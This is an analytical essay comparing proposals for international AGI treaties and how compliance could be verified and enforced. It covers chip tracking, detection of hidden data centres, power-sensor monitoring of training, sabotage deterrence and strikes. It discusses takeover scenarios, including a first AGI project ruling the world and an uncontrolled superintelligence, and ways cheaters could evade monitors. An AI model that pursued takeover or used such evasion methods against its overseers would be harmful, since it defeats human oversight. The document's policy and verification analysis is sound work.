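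The ban on publishing weights is probably the hardest part to achieve. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the plan depends on Beijing telling companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek to stop releasing their strongest models. Governments would also have to agree on which states count as responsible, and Beijing might include Iran, which Washington would surely leave out.

This plan would barely reduce the number of developers allowed to build AGI. A start-up in a friendly country could still try if it bought its chips legally and kept its weights secret. Like any policy of denial, the plan targets misuse, and it relies on the threats of sabotage to deal with the risk of accidents in the leading laboratories. In the long run, Hendrycks and colleagues hope that countries will develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement on sharing the benefits, which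 would be quite close to MAGIC.

### Could the permitted builder take over?

A regime that lets only one project build AGI removes the rivals that might have held that project in check. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could end up governing the world without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AGI obeys. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own. Other governments would then have only as much power as the board allowed.

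This depends on a fast and concentrated burst of progress. If improvement is gradual, or needs chips and factories that the project does not control, other countries will have time to react. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule out the fast version. It also thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because the company's government could seize it first.

A government might acquire such a monopoly even without a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that an American president might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible American-led partnership of allies that could gradually absorb private developers, reducing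 the number of frontier projects from about four to perhaps one. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power, but argues that rising costs may do so anyway. That hasn't happened so far, as about ten developers are now at or near the frontier, on a generous count.

A complete ban also concentrates power, though less dangerously. Under Aguirre's plan, advanced chips could need regular permission to keep running. The company that sold them would grant it by default, and whoever granted it could switch off other people's computers. Aguirre suggests that chips could require signatures from several authorities instead. This is a sensible precaution, since no single company or government could then use the permissions against others.

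### Would shared control last?

The usual remedy is to divide the votes among several governments. Forethought would fix each country's share in advance, because voting by population would reward whichever country could create the most new citizens, including digital ones. It would also give control to a group of democracies. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. That is some reason to trust the group, but one country would have 52% of the votes and so matters most.

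Votes bind a powerful member only while it needs the other members. At first the United States would need Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and foreign researchers. An AGI that could replace some of these would weaken the bargaining position of the United States' partners when they most needed it. Forethought's earlier paper on a single Western project makes a similar point about all internal checks. A company that abuses its customers can lose them to a rival, but a project without rivals can drop a rule it finds inconvenient.

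For this reason the Intelsat plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

These measures would hold members to the agreement better than votes would. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, the other eight founders would still have half the computing power and enough pieces to unlock the model, so they could run an equally strong AI of their own. But encryption protects a stored model much better than a running one, and soldiers who took over a data centre would probably disable the kill switch first. The switch would also let any one of the nine leaders threaten to halt the project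 over an unrelated quarrel.

Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. If founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, the United States would keep most of them, and the threat would be much weaker.

Another remedy is a time limit. Forethought's arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The original Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5%. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, its share could not exceed 40%, an American company lost the job of managing the system, and members found it easier to set up their own regional networks. The United States had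 expected this from the start. It cared most about the early decisions and was willing to give up influence later in exchange for a quick deal.

The NPT is a less encouraging precedent, since its members turned a 25-year term into an indefinite one. With AGI, a five-year limit might also come too late. If progress was fast, the United States could be strong enough to refuse new terms long before the deadline, and the draft treaty has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. Under a stricter version, the project's right to train new models would expire at the deadline unless the members renewed it. The smaller partners could then gain by waiting, at least while they could still enforce the rule.

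### Haves and have-nots again

A country shut out of AGI might give up a large part of its future income, whereas most countries that accepted the NPT gave up a weapon they did not especially want and could not have sold. Aguirre puts the world's yearly output at about $100 trillion, and AI companies hope to capture a significant part of it by automating work. Forethought values today's satellite communications market at about $23 billion, so Intelsat's members were bargaining over far less.

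Aguirre's ban is the fairest proposal on paper because it applies to everyone. It would still favour rich countries, since Tool AI also needs chips, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. MAGIC would be open to all countries and would share its benefits fairly among members, but Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing them. They also admit that inclusion conflicts with security, so most members would help enforce the ban without seeing the most advanced research. Forethought says that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept.

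*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions two arguments for sharing the benefits of AI. One is that everyone bears some of the risk, so everyone should get some of the gains. The other treats sharing as a deal, like the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries can expect payment when others use their plants and animals for research. A deal is easier to enforce because the poorer side can withhold something. The Netherlands could refuse to sell its chipmaking machines, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold, so they would depend on the builders' sense of fairness.

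### What outsiders would get

Forethought's 10% share for countries in good standing is the most specific offer so far. If every country qualified, India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the project for free. The United States would own 52% but would pay for its share. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy one.

If the project paid out a profit of $10 trillion a year, the 10% would still come to $1 trillion, several times what rich countries now give in aid. But dividends are not on the plan's list of major decisions, so the United States could decide alone to reinvest all the profit. The members could also cut off a country's payments by deciding that it was not in good standing.

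Other proposals offer access to the AI itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests giving safe technology to countries that join an international regime and accept its rules. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that leading countries might welcome this too, because it would enlarge their market. That is probably right, but the new customers would depend on a foreign supplier, which makes the offer weaker than it looks. A developer can cut off online access in seconds, so a country that had rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign AI would be easier to coerce than one that had never used it.

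Forethought also proposes that the project promise never to use AI to violate another country's sovereignty. Ukraine received a similar promise in 1994, when Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders as it gave up its Soviet warheads. Russia broke the pledge twenty years later, and Ukraine had no way to enforce it.

Outsiders can rely most on benefits that nobody can take back. MAGIC's scientists would begin with specialised systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and share the discoveries with every member. Once a laboratory in Kenya has the formula for a new malaria drug, no one can withdraw it. Early cash payments would work the same way, as would data centres in poorer countries, if those centres could run only approved models.

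In a related proposal for sharing power within a country, Hendrycks and colleagues would give each citizen a key to a small amount of computing power that only that person could use or rent out. They argue that money alone is a fragile benefit because a government can stop paying it, while a key would give people some of the leverage that workers now have when they strike. Countries could share computing power in the same way, but a key is worth little if someone else controls the building that houses the chips.

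The most durable benefit outsiders could receive would be a copy of the AGI's weights, but a non-proliferation regime exists to prevent that. They would instead receive medicines, money and limited computing power. The more computing power they received, and the fewer the restrictions on it, the sooner they could build their own AGI.

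## Could compliance be checked?

Inspectors could probably catch a country that secretly trained a frontier-scale model in one large data centre. They would be much less likely to catch one that broke MIRI's lower limit in an ordinary-looking warehouse, and they would have almost no chance of finding every copy of an open-weight model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: steering new chips into monitored sites, finding hidden chips, and checking what the monitored chips do. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training gets cheaper. In the other two jobs, inspectors already know which chips to watch.

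### Chip factories

Chip factories are the easiest thing to check because there are so few. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

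Inspectors would count the chips as they left the production line and follow them through testing, packaging and delivery. They could easily tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of certain former missile plants for up to thirteen years and to weigh, or sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left.

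No international body counts AI chips this way today, but doing so would take political agreement more than new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex. It would be harder to deal with a government that keeps inspectors out of a known factory. China is developing its own chip industry, and Meituan has already trained a large model without Nvidia hardware. A treaty that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would miss Chinese chips, so China would have to let inspectors into its factories too.

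### Chip sales and smuggling

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would rely on a register to track chips after they left the factory. Each country would list the chips in its larger clusters, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction, so that an owner could not remove it from the list and then secretly repair it. Inspectors would compare the list with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies.

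Today's records of AI chips are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. It is harder to find out which building a chip is in than who owns it. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the chips.

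American export controls show how hard it is to track chips when buyers want to hide them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the chips reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any.

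Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a data centre operator in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said the company's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after someone blocked inspections of some shipments. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Representative Brian Mast, who had questioned the general counsel the day before, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company making video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

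BusinessToday's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang promised to deploy tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Such software may well catch ordinary smugglers, but Scher and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably defeat it on today's chips, and that owners could decline to install it.

Forbidden users can also access chips remotely, without moving them. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A register of chip locations would not detect this use, because the chips would still be where they were supposed to be.

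Inspectors would need to know who was using a chip as well as where it was. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on location, user and use that governments could introduce in about a year. The US export-control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks.

The record of chip smuggling is only a partial guide to how a treaty would work. China has no duty to enforce American export controls, but as a treaty member it would have to find smuggled chips on its territory and declare them. But if China wanted to cheat, these are probably the chips it would hide, because no seller's records show where they went.

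### Large data centres

Inspectors could find the biggest data centres by satellite. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the equipment stands out.

A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

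Electricity records would help to locate data centres, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. Once inside, inspectors would immediately be able to tell the two apart.

These methods work best when nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government that tried seriously to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could succeed, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. To find such a site, intelligence agencies would depend on intercepted messages, suppliers' accounts, or information from construction workers.

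Inspectors would need good leads before demanding entry. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to hold 100 H100s.

Scher and colleagues' timetable is ambitious. They expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the remaining clusters, although the draft gives countries only 120 days to declare them all.

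### How large a site must they find?

MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice, a training run might get about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a data centre with 100,000 chips would take about seven hours. MIRI's estimates are shorter because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and more efficient use of the chips.

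The table compares MIRI's limit with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | No |
| 100 | 10 months | 400 years | Only with a tip-off |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 40 years | Perhaps |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | Usually, unless someone hides it |
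| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | Very probably |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break MIRI's limit in a month, but it would be too small for a training run on Grok 4's scale. The limit a treaty sets heavily affects how much cheating inspectors could detect. The next table shows how many chips a secret project would need to break each limit within a year.

| Limit on training | Proposals that use it | H100s needed to break it in a year | Would inspectors find the site? |
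|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft, the 2023 compute cap, MAGIC | 80 | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | A 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors | 800 | Perhaps |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's plan, Intelsat for AGI | 80,000 | Probably |

Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty does not specify its threshold, so nobody can yet say what its inspectors would have to find. Inspectors under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan would mainly need to detect missing chips, because the plan does not cap training.

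A low limit on training compute is harder to check, but the violations inspectors miss are less dangerous, at least at first. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today would probably be weaker than models anyone can already download. The inspectors MIRI proposes might miss many small violations and still catch a project big enough to surpass the most capable existing models.

### What a data centre is computing

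In a declared data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were running an existing model, which MIRI's draft allows, or training a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

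Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until much more research and testing is done. Governments could start using the other three methods with relatively little preparation.

One technical approach resembles a nuclear audit. The operator declares every job its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. They then subtract the time taken by all the declared jobs from the site's total computing time. If the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

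The audit would have to be extremely accurate to enforce a low limit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a run just above MIRI's limit would take less than 1% of their time, or less than 0.1% at a site ten times larger. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheat at the larger site would have to hide nearly 80% of the year's computation, which even a rough audit would detect.

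Sensors could detect training as it happens. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a small language model, and flagged anything different. Kimpson then disguised training in five ways, and the software flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded segments that contained it. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

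Kimpson's software learns only from permitted work, so it doesn't need examples of cheating. Two other studies from 2026 trained detectors on such examples, and the detectors did well overall but much worse against some unfamiliar disguises. If the operator tampers with the initial recording of permitted work, though, Kimpson's software can miss hidden training without giving any sign that it has failed.

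The experiment is promising, but it used a single chip and a small model. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for the same pattern on many chips at once, but Kimpson did not test this.

The network between chips could also help verify compliance. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could then run a model but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this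 would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. But the limit would be less effective if developers found a way to train models with less communication between chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. As the title suggests, a basic difficulty is that rival governments have no processor they both trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from the record whether the chips had done anything forbidden.

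Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. However, close access creates a risk of spying on a company's model weights or a defence ministry's secrets.

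It is also much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than what an existing one is being used for. Scher and colleagues admit they do not know how hard it would be to stop existing models from doing forbidden AI research. AI companies already scan conversations for signs that users are trying to make biological weapons, but a government could turn off such a scanner for its own staff.

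### Checks built into chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls inside or attached to a chip, could do some of an inspector's work. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Other mechanisms could log a chip's activity or stop it from working until someone renewed its licence.

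These mechanisms are not ready to use against a determined state. The location check depends on a secret key stored in each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's position. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. In late 2025 they wrote that they knew of no significant progress since then. If they are right, such mechanisms might be available between late 2027 and late 2030, and manufacturers would then need more time to put them into new chips.

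Retrofitting existing chips could be faster. Scher and Thiergart described a separate guard processor that would watch an AI chip from inside a sealed case and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Trust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. The Chinese government would have good reason to refuse chips that an American company had designed to report on their users or shut down on command, and the US government would have the same reason to refuse Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning finished chips to check that they match a published design, but they list this among the unsolved research problems.

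### Researchers

AI research is harder to monitor than chips because it often needs little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring, and Scher calls clusters of eight effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a serious project would eventually need bigger and more visible tests.

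Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. Some would apply to known AI companies:

- Auditors could work full-time inside the companies, as US government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Software could scan a company's code for forbidden methods and report only violations, which would help protect trade secrets.
- Several employees from different departments could sign regular statements that they knew of no forbidden research.

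Detecting secret projects would require older methods. Inspectors could interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors are allowed to interview staff at the plants they visit. Scher also suggests lie detectors, but scientists have not shown that these screen people reliably. Intelligence agencies could watch for experts who suddenly stop publishing or change jobs. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to watch.

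Whistleblowers would be especially valuable, and governments could start rewarding them now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Insiders are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 staff would have a 92% chance of exposure that year, but one with 20 staff would have only a 10% chance. The chances may be lower in a police state, as the long secrecy of the huge Soviet germ weapons programme suggests.

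AI could soon make secret research teams much smaller. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. AI systems have no families to put at risk and no use for a reward, and copies of them are harder to find than people. But if inspectors knew where an AI was running, they could read everything it wrote without invading a person's privacy.

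A ban could still slow research a great deal without catching every violator, because most scientists obey the law and few investors would fund illegal work. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative.

### Copied weights

Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a model's weights. If a model is still secret, they could try to keep its weights inside a monitored data centre with a slow outside connection. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need two weeks to send out weights the size of Kimi K3's, which take up 1.56 terabytes, and guards might notice in that time. The guards would also have to search people at the door for hard drives.

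Once a developer has published a model's weights, inspectors can only watch the hardware that people use to run or improve it. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The weights of Kimi K3 would not fit in the chip memory of an unmonitored cluster, but those of smaller open models would fit easily.

A more serious gap is that someone could improve a strong open model instead of training a new one. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s would reach in about six months. The same chips would need five years to reach the limit on new models.

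### Cheaper and more scattered training

Better algorithms will make every hidden site more useful. Suppose a model takes 100,000 H100s five months to train today. If the compute required keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in about two years 10,000 H100s could train an equally good model in five months, and in about four years 1,000 could. Satellites would probably spot a site with 100,000 chips but miss one with 1,000. Faster chips would shrink the sites further.

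MIRI proposes banning research that reduces the compute needed for training, but that ban is harder to check than the limit on compute that it protects. If secret research continued, inspectors might still count chips accurately but be less and less able to infer from the count what those chips could do.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could also split a large training run among data centres with about 5,000 chips each. Each centre would draw roughly 5 megawatts, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. This is one reason they prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Tracking works well for new chips, but it can't account for the million or so that may already be missing from the records.

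### How much warning would there be?

A government that left a treaty openly could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips. This would warn other countries, but they might have little time to respond. With 100,000 H100s, the government would pass MIRI's limit in seven hours. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take five months. With the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the same run would take about nine days, if every chip could work on it at once. A run ten times larger would take about three months.

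Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce superintelligence, so it is unclear which of these figures matters most. A secret run would leave other countries with even less time, because part of the run would be over before they found out about it. If inspectors took two months to find a hidden site with 100,000 chips, they would still have three months to stop a run on Grok 4's scale.

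The surest way to get more warning is to have fewer chips. MIRI's draft would let its council limit the production of new chips so that no country could build up a stockpile. Scher and colleagues also considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they doubted the extra time would be worth losing the AI services people already use.

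## What would happen to a state that refused to join or cheated?

Inspectors can report a breach, but only governments can respond to it. The responses in the main proposals range from refusing to sell chips to bombing data centres. The milder ones could work fairly well against most countries, but none of the proposed measures would work reliably against the United States or China.

### Chips, trade and sanctions

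MIRI's draft would ban the sale of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, and MIRI expects this to stop most of them from building superintelligence. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced chips, and the chips non-members already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-members, whose companies might otherwise profit from looser rules. Researchers who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring.

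An embargo is much weaker against a country that has already stockpiled chips, because the chips would last for years and better algorithms would make each one more useful. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips joins. It also sees a risk that members would give up on the agreement and restart their own projects if they doubted that they could stop an outside one.

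A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the council would act only by consensus, so it could do none of this to the United States or China without that country's agreement.

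MIRI cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that seeks a forbidden technology, but two decades of sanctions have not stopped North Korea from building dozens of warheads. Sanctions had more effect on Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, so other governments may now doubt that compliance would bring lasting relief.

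### Denial by one government

Even without a treaty, the United States already denies AI technology to other countries. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, who have far less computing power than their American rivals, but the best Chinese models are still only months behind. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which American export rules can't restrict.

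A single government can also relax its export controls in exchange for revenue. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A treaty that included China would probably be much harder to evade, because China, the main target of today's controls, would be helping to enforce controls on everyone else.

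In 2026 the United States extended its export controls from chips to finished models. Miotti, who proposed the 2023 compute cap, describes the case in Persuasion. In April, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model widely because the model was so good at cyberattacks. It later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic disabled both, presumably because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

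The Anthropic case shows how quickly a government can cut off access to a model that runs on a company's own computers. The government could not have cut off an open-weight model this way. The order restricted who could use the models but not who could build them, and Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1, by September. A sudden ban like this probably encourages other countries to build their own frontier models, which would increase the number of AGI projects.

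### What MIRI's draft says about force

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets members take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The target can be a member, a non-member or a private group. The actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The article also sets limits:

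- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, members first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- An action must be necessary and proportionate, and members must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical".
- Nobody may use an action as a pretext to take territory, change a government or extract resources.
- The attacker publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once they are met.
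- The Executive Council reviews every action and can penalise misuse.

In return, members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or to retaliate for it.

Most of these safeguards depend on the attacker's own judgement or take effect after the attack. Under Article X, inspectors can't enter a suspected site unless the whole council agrees, but under Article XII a single member can decide to bomb it. The review is also weak against the two most powerful members, since either could veto a finding against itself. Requiring the council's approval for any strike that isn't urgent would be safer, though a guilty council member could then block the strike.

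The legal argument is also weak. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and most international lawyers reject a right to strike against a still-distant threat. Members might agree among themselves to tolerate such strikes, but they can't waive the rights of a country that never joined.

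Scher and colleagues reply that states take such actions anyway, and that stating the rules openly makes the threat and its limits clearer. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also cites the 2025 strikes as a precedent and argues that preventing human extinction could justify even a war.

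These cases show that governments are willing to use force against weapons programmes, but not that other countries will accept it or that it will succeed. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with American support. Iraq then expanded its secret nuclear programme.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers could restrain one another even without a treaty. They think the first country with superintelligence might be able to overpower all the others, and might also lose control of the system, which could then destroy everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. They would also be able to, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are difficult to hide or bury. Hendrycks and colleagues call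 this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A government worried about a rival's project would first spy on it and issue warnings. It might then secretly corrupt a training run, launch open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres or their power stations. A rival that expected this would have little reason to spend heavily on a project it could never finish. To avoid an accidental war, governments would explain in advance what would trigger each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see roughly what was happening inside.

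Critics have tested the idea against the usual conditions for deterrence, the first of which is a clear red line. Hendrycks proposes one at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that companies automate their research gradually, so a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Its author also thinks a line so close to superintelligence would leave very little time to respond.

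Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is a fair point about attacks, which are hostile and sudden, but it is less convincing for AI research, because a company could cross the line during what it and its government regard as ordinary product development.

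A government also has to detect that its rival has crossed the line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not how capable its models are. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest threatening sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

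### Would sabotage be enough?

Sabotage would probably delay an AI project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. MIRI cites an estimate that even Stuxnet damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* reports that in war games its author had seen, China and the United States regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued anyway.

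Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country giving up its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well carry on and hope. Suppose a programme costs $500 billion and success would be worth $50 trillion to the government. If the government ignored the danger of losing control of the AI, any chance of success above 1% would make the attempt worthwhile. To change that calculation, rivals would have to threaten something besides the AI programme, and that would begin to look like ordinary war.

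Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy can be useful even if it only causes delay. A determined rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and the particular methods that others had threatened to attack would become less attractive. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. That is a reasonable aim, but those governments would have limited time to agree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that such a regime would be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will keep making advanced AI easier to build.

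The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might well choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation, and that most past sabotage happened in wartime.

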